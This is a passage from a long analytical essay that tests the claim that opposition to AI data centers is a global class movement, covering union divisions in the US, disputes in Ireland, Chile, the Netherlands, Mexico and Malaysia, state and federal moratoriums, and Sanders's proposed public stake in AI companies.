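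This is closer to populism than to class consciousness in the Marxist sense. Populists divide society into the people and an elite, so the owner of a small construction firm can count himself among the people even if he pays his workers as little as possible. Brecher himself sees little common ideology in the movement and thinks it could as easily come to resemble the Tea Party, the conservative revolt that began in 2009, as Occupy Wall Street.

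The Ypsilanti campaign illustrates how far the cooperation goes. Samantha Stewart, one of its organizers, told Truthout that it has at least 17 working groups, each free to do what it likes. She said people with Trump signs in their yards also "absolutely hate the data center", but they don't get along especially well with her group, which is multiracial and "very trans". The Trump supporters therefore organize separately, and the groups coordinate. They share an opponent and a deadline, but a common political program would require them to agree on much more, starting with what should happen to the land.

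The reasons for opposition also vary by place. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the national movement as "a series of distinct fights unfolding simultaneously". *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points out that Black environmental organizers had been fighting pollution for years before many of the newer groups existed. For them, a data center may be the latest in a series of polluting facilities, while a farming town may never have had industry nearby.

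Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026) argues that the left has an opening because both major parties take money from the technology industry. That hope is reasonable, but it assumes that socialists still have to bring class politics to the movement, whereas Robinson writes as if class politics were already there. The evidence fits *Jacobin*'s view better, although opponents' anger at rich technology companies gives socialists a starting point.

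### Unions that want the work

The electricians' union is campaigning against bans on data centers, and its members are working class by almost any definition. They earn wages, most learned their trade through an apprenticeship, and they belong to the kind of organization that Marx expected to lead workers' struggles.

In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any bill that would ban data center construction. The union has an interest in this construction because electrical subcontractors receive between 45% and 70% of what a typical data center costs to build, according to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026). The union also wants strong labor standards and wants data center owners to pay their fair share of grid costs.

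North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella group representing 14 trades, has made agreements with OpenAI, Meta and the asset manager BlackRock. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, reports that these deals fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring. In April the group signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for the disputed data center in Saline, Michigan. About 700 union tradespeople were working there by August, and the companies expected thousands more.

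The companies get political help in return. Union officers encourage members to attend hearings in their work clothes, so the workers in the room may be there to support the project. In September five construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns, in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the alliance as a multimillion-dollar campaign in seven states to prevent moratoriums. It allies organized workers with some of the owners Robinson has in mind. *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (SMACNA, 2026), published by an association of sheet metal contractors, credits unions with helping to weaken or defeat restrictions in four states.

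Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, argues that a union boycott would achieve nothing. "They're not stopping because of organized labor," he told Fortune (2026). He has a point, since only about a third of data center construction is union work and nonunion contractors would gladly take that too. But the companies' willingness to pay for an alliance suggests that they value the unions' political support. They probably value it more because so many residents oppose data centers, which makes electricians' support at county hearings more useful to companies such as OpenAI.

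#### The AFL-CIO's resolution

Most of these unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of about 65 unions with nearly 15 million members. At its June convention, delegates had to find a position that the whole federation could accept. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that their resolution demands that data centers use union labor and that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs. It also calls for workplace protections against AI, including disclosure when employers use it in hiring, but doesn't call for a halt to construction.

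National Nurses United has endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national moratorium. Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, wants construction to slow down and said the resolution fell short, although her union hasn't formally endorsed the bill. The American Federation of Teachers doesn't support a moratorium, but its affiliate for university professors does. *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a similar split among Nevada's unions, though it hadn't yet caused a serious rift.

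The federation's president, Liz Shuler, openly describes politics in terms of class. "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires," she said of politicians in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Her federation still wants the data centers built. People who see politics as a conflict between workers and the rich can conclude that workers should get a better deal from the construction.

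### Hogan and Lerner on the split

Ginny Hogan, in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), attributes the division to timing. Data centers create jobs now, while AI threatens to eliminate jobs later, mostly those of other workers. She writes that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides, but she thinks the construction unions could still ally with opponents of data centers. Public anger gives them a chance to demand more from AI companies on safety and job protection.

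Her explanation of the conflict is convincing, but "blue-collar" and "white-collar" don't describe the two sides very well. Labor Notes reports that local unions of hotel staff and home care workers have joined coalitions against data centers, and hotel cleaners aren't usually considered white-collar. The divide is more between unions whose members build data centers and other unions.

Stephen Lerner thinks the construction unions are misjudging even their own interests. He has been a union organizer for about 50 years and helped lead Justice for Janitors, which organized more than 100,000 workers. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he writes that 80% of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War and only 11% do now. The industry has gained almost 7 million jobs since then, but union membership has stayed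 at around 1 million. In his view, construction workers have had plenty of jobs but too few union jobs.

Lerner explains how a boom can make this worse. Unions used to negotiate master agreements that covered most of the construction work in an area. They now rely more on project labor agreements, which set terms for a single large project. Members move to the big projects because the pay is best there, and nonunion contractors take over the work on schools and shops that they leave behind. When the big project ends, the union no longer controls the ordinary work. He says this happened in Washington, DC, while union members were building the Metro in the 1970s and 1980s.

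The mechanism is plausible, but the Metro can't explain much of the national decline, because construction unions also declined in those decades in cities that built no subway. Data centers are also still a small part of the industry, and Hogan puts them at 2.3% of US construction spending. If a third of that work is union, and union members do about 11% of all construction, data centers provide roughly 7% of union work. Losing that much work would be painful, but most locals would survive it.

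The risk is far greater in a few places. Data centers provide 60% of the work for one IBEW local in Columbus, Ohio, according to an apprentice interviewed by Labor Notes. The magazine calls her Sandra Boyd, a pseudonym, because union officers don't want members to criticize the projects publicly. She said the sites hire mostly apprentices and a lower tier of temporary workers, with almost no fully qualified electricians to train them. If that is typical, something close to the deskilling that Braverman described is happening on union jobs.

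Labor Notes interviewed members of nine locals and heard a lot of anger about conditions. An electrician in Silicon Valley described 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site so crowded that people yelled at one another to move their ladders. Others worried about higher utility bills or about their union becoming a pariah in the community. Unhappy members may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews can't show how common these views are, but they do suggest that members are less enthusiastic than their officers.

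Lerner proposes that unions join the opposition instead, because in his experience they grow when they belong to a larger movement. That may be good advice for a union of janitors or nurses, but an electricians' local in Columbus would give up most of its current work for members it might gain later, and its officers have to win the next union election.

### Workers who gain and workers who lose

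None of this rules out a working-class struggle, which doesn't require workers to be unanimous. A strike still counts as one if a third of the workforce crosses the picket line. But the workers who cross usually get the same raise if the strike succeeds, whereas electricians lose work if opponents block a data center. Their interests differ from the neighbors', so better political education wouldn't end the disagreement.

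The workers who build a data center often live elsewhere and take their wages home, while residents live near the data center after it is built. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* notes that electricians and other well-paid construction workers often travel from project to project across the country.

Robinson's claim about position can still hold if it means that workers lose on balance, even though some gain. The best evidence for it is still the cost that utilities can shift onto households. Holtzman's medians add a little support because they show the industry moving toward less wealthy areas. Median household income is $105,000 in neighborhoods with operating data centers and $89,000 in those with proposed ones. But $89,000 is slightly above the national median, so this is not evidence that companies are seeking out the poor.

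The University of Virginia survey also asked non-supporters how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, both overall and among people with household incomes under $75,000, but it rose to $50,000 among those above $150,000, so buying consent would cost a company least in poorer places. Paying $10,000 to each of Saline's 3,000 residents would have cost $30 million, or about 0.2% of the $16 billion project, and might have won over half the non-supporters. Nationally, another 22% would require more than $1 million. People may respond differently to a real offer, but for many opponents the dispute seems to be partly about price. That doesn't make it less of a class conflict, since strikes also usually end with a payment.

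The electricians, by contrast, can earn far more from a data center than it adds to their bills. Suppose one of them earns $50 an hour, with time and a half for overtime. In a 58-hour week, the 18 hours of overtime bring in $1,350. If the data center forces the utility into an expensive expansion, as in the earlier example, her household pays $250 more for electricity over a year. Her overtime more than covers that in her first week on the site, while a neighbor who works at the grocery store pays the same increase with no extra income from the project.

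## Fights in other countries and the claim of a global movement

Robinson calls the resistance global, so American polls and ballots can test only part of his claim. His essay also names disputes in Ireland, Mexico, Chile, the Netherlands and Malaysia. He gives Ireland most of a paragraph and the others one sentence each. The disputes have less in common than his list suggests.

### Ireland

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Homes used 28%. Data centers accounted for more than three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over that decade. Robinson is right about the scale, but he attributes the national share to Dublin's data centers alone.

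Irish opponents won an early victory in 2018, when Apple abandoned a $1 billion project in the western town of Athenry after objectors had taken the case to the Supreme Court. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), an article by campaigners and a funder, reports that the government then passed legislation that had large applications bypass local councils, and that opponents united behind a moratorium bill in parliament. But it was the grid operator that imposed a pause in 2021, stopping new connections around Dublin because it feared blackouts. Data centers' electricity consumption still nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, presumably because sites that already had connections kept adding servers.

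The pause lapsed in December 2025. The energy regulator now lets new data centers connect if 80% of their energy comes from new renewable sources. Friends of the Earth Ireland and two other environmental groups are suing to overturn the new rules.

Robinson writes that data centers could add up to nearly $740 to an Irish household's bills over the next decade. The estimate comes from *The Cost of Data Centres*, a study by the ecological economist Seán Fearon, which Friends of the Earth Ireland and the campaign network Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned. It is the highest of three scenarios, €644 in total from 2025 to 2034, or about €64 a year. The Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade* gives the other two totals as €461 and €295.

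Fearon's reasoning starts with wholesale power markets, where the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for every seller. In Ireland, that is often a gas plant. Data centers run day and night, so the grid needs gas in more hours. Suppose power costs €120 per megawatt-hour when gas sets the price and €40 when it doesn't. If data centers raise the share of hours when gas sets the price from 50% to 60%, the average price rises from €80 to €88. A household that uses 4.2 megawatt-hours a year then pays about €34 more.

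This mechanism is uncontroversial, but measuring its effect means estimating what prices would have been without the data centers. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Data centres have drained €715 million from the Irish economy* (2026) presents the study's estimate for 2015 to 2023 as money already lost, equal to €360 per household. In the study's more cautious wording, quoted in FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island*, the average household "may have paid" that amount. The study also models wholesale prices, so any saving from spreading the cost of power lines over more customers would have to be counted separately.

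Irish politicians disagree about the remedy. RTÉ, the public broadcaster, reports that the deputy prime minister warned against treating data centers as "bogeymen". Paul Lawless, of the small nationalist party Aontú, wants a law regulating the prices data centers pay, because a family pays almost twice as much per unit of electricity. Large users pay less per unit in most countries, partly because they need less of the local network, so the gap isn't necessarily a subsidy. The socialist party People Before Profit wants a moratorium and price controls for households, according to its *Conor Reddy Slams 'Data Centre Levy' on Soaring Household Electricity Costs*.

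### Mexico

Residents near a Microsoft data center in Mexico say that power cuts have become more frequent since it opened in 2024 and that water outages can last for weeks, affecting schools and hospitals. Robinson correctly attributes these claims to the residents. *The New York Times* reported similar complaints from the central state of Querétaro in 2025, along with Microsoft's reply that it had found no sign its data centers had contributed to the outages.

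In Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a conversation with the AI researcher Kate Crawford, the architect Marina Otero Verzier states as fact that the growth of data centers in Mexico has left people nearby without water or energy. She gives no figures. Querétaro is a dry state that had shortages before Microsoft arrived, so the timing alone is weak evidence that data centers are to blame. A better test would compare outage records from before and after the opening with records from similar towns farther away.

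Robinson mentions no protest, organization or demand in Mexico, and no outcome. The residents have a serious grievance, but a grievance isn't yet resistance.

### Chile

Google planned a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that would have drawn on the city's overstretched aquifer. The water rights group Mosacat opposed the project, and its founder, Tania Rodríguez, told *Time* that Chile didn't need to give up water so that people in richer countries could "draw funny pictures on AI". In 2024 a court ruled that Google hadn't properly accounted for climate change when assessing the project's effect on the aquifer, and the company said it would start again with air cooling. Residents halted a second Google project, in nearby Quilicura, the same year, according to Waging Nonviolence.

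Robinson writes that activists "shut down Google's expansion plans". That description fits Quilicura better than Cerrillos, where the court sent Google back to redesign the project. Otero Verzier, who worked with residents in Quilicura, says Google's older data center there is one of the data centers that have used the local wetlands for cooling water.

The Chilean government invited her to help draft its national data center plan, published in 2025. Officials mapped areas close to power supplies where building would do little harm to communities and ecosystems, and invited companies to build there. The plan also envisions consulting residents and having companies provide their own clean energy.

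Another decision by the same government weakened the opponents' position. Companies had to file environmental reports only because they stored diesel for backup generators, and residents and journalists learned from those reports how much water and electricity a data center would use. The government then raised the diesel threshold for filing above what data centers store, so opponents of the next project may not be able to get the kind of evidence that helped win the Cerrillos case.

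### The Netherlands

Robinson writes that protesters blocked access to the site of a planned Microsoft data center in the Netherlands in June 2026. He doesn't say who they were, what they wanted or how long they stayed.

A larger protest followed on 6 November, when hundreds of people forced their way onto a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam and some climbed onto the roof. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) reports that police arrested up to 200 people. The protest didn't stop the project. The organizers, a group called Geef Tegengas (roughly "push back"), also campaign against fossil fuels, extractivism and militarization. They say the data center will use as much electricity as all Amsterdam's households and delay the construction of 30,000 homes. Microsoft told the broadcaster NOS that it respects peaceful protest but doesn't condone breaking the law or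 endangering people.

An earlier Dutch campaign did stop a data center, even though the local council had approved it. In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years without revealing its name. Residents, farmers and the climate group Extinction Rebellion objected, and Extinction Rebellion members occupied the council building. The council approved the project in December.

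The national government then imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale projects, a local party that opposed the data center won a majority on the council, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the project in July 2022. The government later limited data centers above 70 megawatts to two designated sites.

The campaign succeeded through elections and parliament, and not all of its supporters objected to capital. Many residents disliked giving scarce renewable power to a foreign corporation for little local benefit, and a Dutch factory owner waiting for a grid connection might well have agreed with them. The national limit also seems to have gaps. Amsterdam has nearly half a million households, and at about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year each, together they use over 100 megawatts on average. If Geef Tegengas is right about Microsoft's site, the site either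 predated the limit or fell under an exception.

### Malaysia

Residents of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, demanded compensation for dust and noise in what Robinson describes as the country's first data center protest. He doesn't name the company or say whether anyone was paid. The allegation is the most modest of the five, and it is easy to believe because any large building site produces dust and noise. Inspectors could confirm it with a few weeks of measurements. The dust should end with construction, but cooling fans may keep making noise for as long as the data center runs.

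Johor's government has courted data centers, but it also screens applications for their water and power use and has rejected some. The protesters and the state government may disagree less than Robinson's description implies, because both accept data centers under certain conditions.

### Bargaining with capital and challenging it

Compensation might end the dispute in Johor. People who demand compensation accept that the company will build and ask it to pay for a cost it has imposed on its neighbors. Lawless's proposal for electricity prices is similar.

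Other disputes end with a redesign. Campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning there. They learned that cooling the data center would take 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, although the local supply was already badly strained. Their slogan, "No es sequía, es saqueo" (it's not drought, it's pillage), challenged the company's right to the water. But the project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water.

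Zeewolde's residents wanted no data center on any terms. That is a firmer demand, but Meta kept its money and could invest it elsewhere. A continent-wide moratorium goes further because it would limit what owners may do with their capital even if they offered to pay for all the harm. More than 100 European groups now support one. They want construction to stop until there is a democratic way to decide which projects are needed, so most of them leave room for data centers found to be needed.

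Some organizers oppose building any more data centers. Max Schulze of Leitmotiv, a Dutch digital rights group, told Turki that only about 35% of data center capacity in Germany and 30% in the Netherlands is in use. Operators keep some capacity free for busy periods and breakdowns, and spare room on ordinary servers doesn't help a company that needs AI chips, so these figures alone don't show that new construction is wasteful.

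Protesters in Amsterdam carried signs saying "We say No to AI!", but people can reject AI without challenging capital. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might oppose a publicly owned data center as strongly as a private one, while a socialist might welcome the public one.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to emphasize issues other than class. Social Change Lab, a research group, tested 11 arguments about AI's harms in a randomized trial with 3,467 participants. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, while job losses ranked much lower. People who say they would act may not do so, but organizers who believe the result have reason to put water use ahead of jobs in their leaflets.

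### People who want data centers

Robinson hardly mentions people in poorer countries who want data centers. Crawford says less wealthy governments see AI as a commitment to the future and a chance for economic growth. They also take larger risks, because many of their countries already struggle with water shortages and weak grids, as Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) points out.

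Independence may be a better reason than income for a country to build data centers. A country that keeps its hospital records and tax files on servers abroad depends on foreign companies and courts. Brazil's government has promoted domestic data centers and local data storage as "digital sovereignty", which The Ideas Letter treats as a possible beginning of real resistance to American technology companies. Europeans make a similar argument. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that building data centers is "fundamentally necessary to maintain sovereignty", though he wants governments to decide first what they need AI for.

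A Microsoft-owned data center in Querétaro gives Mexico some tax and legal authority, but not much independence. Even a locally owned one would probably run on American chips. Crawford describes a proposed US rule, known from leaked documents, that would let American officials inspect foreign sites with 200,000 or more of those chips.

National control can also be bad for residents. At least 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance, according to Waging Nonviolence. A domestic data center could make such systems more secure from foreign interference without making them less intrusive. But some communities want computing of their own. Otero Verzier visited Indigenous-led data centers in Australia that are meant to give Indigenous people control over data about themselves. In the Sámi homeland of northern Europe, however, she found that renewable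 power projects for data centers had encroached on Indigenous land.

Robinson could answer that local officials and landowners who welcome foreign data centers are junior partners of the transnational capitalist class. The Ideas Letter offers an older word for them, "compradors", the local middlemen through whom colonial empires traded and ruled. The word might suit a landowner who sells to a hyperscaler, but it is less fair to a Brazilian official who wants domestic data centers so that Brazil relies less on hyperscalers, or to a nurse in São Paulo who agrees.

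### When a blocked project crosses a border

Black Agenda Report argues that blocked projects move to less powerful American communities, and the same could happen between countries. Crawford calls this "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies choose the place with the weakest rules. Otero Verzier says companies use the globe as a "board game" and plan several projects at once.

The costs make this plausible. Otero Verzier estimates that computing equipment makes up 60% of the cost of a data center, power generation 25%, and land and buildings 15%. A company that abandons a finished $1 billion site can therefore move or sell $600 million of equipment and leave behind land and buildings worth $150 million. It loses far less if it leaves before construction starts. The equipment lasts only three or four years, so the company can reconsider the location each time it buys replacements.

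Johor, Malaysia, is probably the clearest example of one country's limits on data centers pushing them into another. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of the land and power they used, and began accepting a limited number again in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, where land and power were cheaper. Some would have gone there anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the boom Singapore's pause caused. Still, the pause in richer Singapore is probably part of the reason some people in Johor are breathing construction dust.

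Meta's case is less clear. In March 2022, while its Zeewolde project was in trouble, the company announced plans for a data center in Talavera de la Reina, in a dry part of central Spain. Planning there must have started earlier, so the announcement doesn't show that the Spanish project replaced Zeewolde.

Chile's experience is evidence that regulation doesn't automatically drive data center companies away. Many people feared that companies would leave for Argentina or Querétaro, but they stayed, and Otero Verzier thinks they valued Chile's stability. The government's plan imposed rather mild obligations, however, so it doesn't show that companies would also stay under a strict moratorium. Researchers could learn more by tracking rejected projects and recording where the company built next, if it built at all.

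The threat of relocation gives data center opponents in different countries a material reason to cooperate. If a data center leaves a Dutch town for a Spanish one, the two groups of residents have opposing interests until they agree to refuse it together. Trade unions formed across whole industries for much the same reason, to stop employers from playing one workplace off against another. Robinson's essay doesn't mention this reason to cooperate, though it supports his argument better than most of his examples do. But the cooperation has to cover enough places, since a European moratorium would rule out Spain but not Morocco, which Robinson lists among Africa's data center hubs.

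### What would make these fights one movement

Local campaigns could belong to one movement because they share organizations, demands, tactics or targets. Shared targets are the weakest connection, since people in two towns can be angry at Microsoft without having heard of each other. Shared organizations are the strongest, because their members can make decisions together and ask one another for help.

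| Dispute | Target | Main demand | Reported ties abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Government, energy regulator | Moratorium and limits on growth | International environmental groups |
| Mexico | Microsoft | None reported | None reported |
| Chile | Google | Protect scarce water | Advice from researchers abroad |
| Zeewolde, 2021–22 | Meta | Cancel the project | Extinction Rebellion |
| Amsterdam, 2026 | Microsoft | Europe-wide moratorium | European coalition |
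| Johor | Not named | Compensation | None reported |

Robinson's evidence that a global movement "comes into being" includes the AI Resist List, which activists, journalists and scholars launched in May 2026. He describes it as a public database of resistance to AI around the world. It can help people find tactics and allies, but it doesn't show that they have. The compilers could list both the Johor protest and the Amsterdam occupation even if neither group knew about the other. The list is evidence of how widespread resistance is, and of a few people's wish to connect it.

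Groups do share tactics. Otero Verzier says campaigners increasingly exchange strategies and study what worked in Marseille, Amsterdam, Madrid and Santiago. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers* is a guide for local groups across Europe. *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (Sherlock, 2026) quotes a Spanish activist as saying, "We are coordinated and we are together." But tactics that work in one country don't always work in another. Otero Verzier notes that American voters can frighten local politicians, while people in Spain tend to stay loyal to their parties, so opponents go to court.

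Europe comes closest to having a single movement. Climática's *David suma fuerzas frente a Goliat* (2026) reported in October that more than 40 groups in eight countries had joined to demand a moratorium. The coalition had grown to more than 100 groups by its days of action on 6 and 7 November, when it held about a dozen protests, including the one in Amsterdam. At a conference in Berlin that weekend, people who use blockades and sabotage compared experiences with people who go to council meetings. The groups shared an organization and a demand, though organizers described the movement as in its "early stages".

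Shared funding also connects campaigns. The Climate Emergency Fund, an American foundation, has devoted over a third of its 2026 grants to campaigns about AI and data centers, and says it has received requests from four continents. The money helps small groups survive, but it may also draw them toward the arguments a climate funder favors.

#### Down With Data Centers

Down With Data Centers is the group whose language is closest to Robinson's. Its members write of "Big Tech oligarchs" and call data centers the "central nervous system" of AI. They describe themselves as organizers, activists and tech workers from social movements and unions in several countries. In November 2026, the group announced a worldwide weekend of protest for 23 and 24 January 2027. *Down With Data Centers* (2026), its opinion article published in Common Dreams on 5 December, covers climate emissions, mass surveillance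 and military uses of AI.

The group meets more of the conditions for a movement than any of Robinson's five examples. It has an organization, a date, a common target and a shared aim, which is to stop AI as the big technology companies are developing it. It also mentions unions and the destruction of millions of jobs, so its argument is partly about work. But a protest that has been announced may not happen as planned. The group promised action in "dozens of countries" in one headline on 15 November, but gave the number as nineteen in another the same day. On its website, it also invites people who live near a data center to get in touch, which suggests that in some places it is looking for local fights to join.

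#### Is it a class movement?

Robert Bryce, an American energy writer, thinks the backlash is global but doesn't explain it in terms of class. *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech* (Bryce, 2026) compares it to local fights against wind and solar farms, in which residents also worry about property values and their neighborhoods. The comparison fits Zeewolde and Johor fairly well, but not the Amsterdam occupation, whose organizers have a much wider political program, or the Irish campaigners, whose complaint about electricity prices would apply wherever on the grid the data centers were built.

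Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at King's College London, told Euronews (2024) that most data center activists had earlier fought for other causes, such as climate justice or digital rights. He found most of the groups in Europe and Latin America, and their concerns differed considerably between the two regions. If that is still true, experienced activists maintain the international networks, while many of the people with the most immediate grievances, in places like Johor and Querétaro, don't belong to them. The January protests could show whether residents of such places take part, and whether they ask for compensation, a halt to construction or an end to AI.

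## Moratoriums, public ownership and the role of the state

The demand to halt data center construction in the United States has reached Congress. Robinson ends his essay with two proposals from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont: a national moratorium on AI data centers and public ownership of half of the big AI companies. He doesn't fully endorse either, and his doubts about public ownership are among the more careful parts of the essay.

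### The moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cool their hardware directly with liquid. The bill would cover the disputed hyperscale projects but not most older data centers full of email servers.

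The bill would stop companies from upgrading existing AI data centers as well as building new ones. It doesn't define "upgrading", but replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count. Robinson describes the bill as a pause in the development of AI. That would be wrong at first, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, but it would become much more accurate after several years without new chips.

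The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release, and workers would have to share in the gains from AI. New data centers could not raise household bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. Some of these conditions are ordinary regulation, but others are nearly impossible to meet if taken literally, since any data center that runs on gas adds a little to climate change. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions.

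The bill would also ban exports of chips and servers for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, which at first would mean nearly every country. This addresses the worry that blocked projects will move abroad. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* makes a similar case for acting nationally, citing a project that moved across the state line after Memphis residents objected.

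Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in late June. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* shows the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose top Democrat, Frank Pallone, has called for a national moratorium. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the legislation in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both versions expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its session ends in early January 2027.

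### The pauses in New York and Texas

States have gone further. On 4 June the New York legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower moratorium by executive order, covering only data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The Rockland County Business Journal predicted that she would veto the legislature's bill.

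Hochul's order pauses certain state environmental permits while officials study data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. She has said this will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline. The order also has large exceptions. According to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, it doesn't affect local permits, projects that had already completed their applications, or sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research.

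The pause still matters because developers want so much power. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that data centers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts from the state's grid by May, while the whole state uses about 17 on average. Critics called the order a job-killer that would drive investment away, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

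In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit. Depp (2026) reports in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that about 1,800 projects were waiting to connect. They had requested a total of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of the request. Many of these projects will never be built. When the state asked 377 companies for details of their plans, only 28 replied.

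A pause like this can help serious developers, because it may clear speculative projects out of the queue ahead of them. The Texas freeze is therefore weak evidence that a state is turning against the owners of AI. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support.

### Sanders's 50% stake

Sanders's second proposal, a bill he introduced on 18 June, would put half of the AI companies' stock into a sovereign wealth fund. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so everyone should share the wealth it creates.

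The companies would pay a one-time tax in shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, halving existing owners' stakes. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue from AI or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days.

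A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also choose representatives for each company's board, who would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of the company's profits.

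Senator Bernie Sanders' office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American.

It is hard to see where that cash would come from. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so paying the public $350 billion would mean paying the other shareholders $350 billion too. That $700 billion total is nearly as much as the four biggest hyperscalers planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The fund could sell shares instead, if the law allowed it, but it would lose votes. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. As long as the companies keep building at this pace, Sanders probably can't have both the full payment and lasting control.

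Sanders's office also writes that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose money it had invested, but the $1,000 payment would fall to about $500 if share prices halved.

### Altman's response and the 5% proposal

In early June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to meet Sanders. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman supported giving the public equity in AI companies but rejected the 50% figure. Sanders's staff said he had chosen it to give the public decision-making power. In April OpenAI had described a "Public Wealth Fund" of donated shares, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*.

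President Trump also liked the idea of a public stake. Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, much smaller than Sanders did, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are new investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against any government stakes (Ma, 2026).

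By July OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) values the company at $850 billion, which would make that stake worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute too, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

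A small government stake could be useful to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay cut the company's value by 10%, the government would lose $4.25 billion on paper. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

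According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

### US stakes in Intel, MP Materials and other companies

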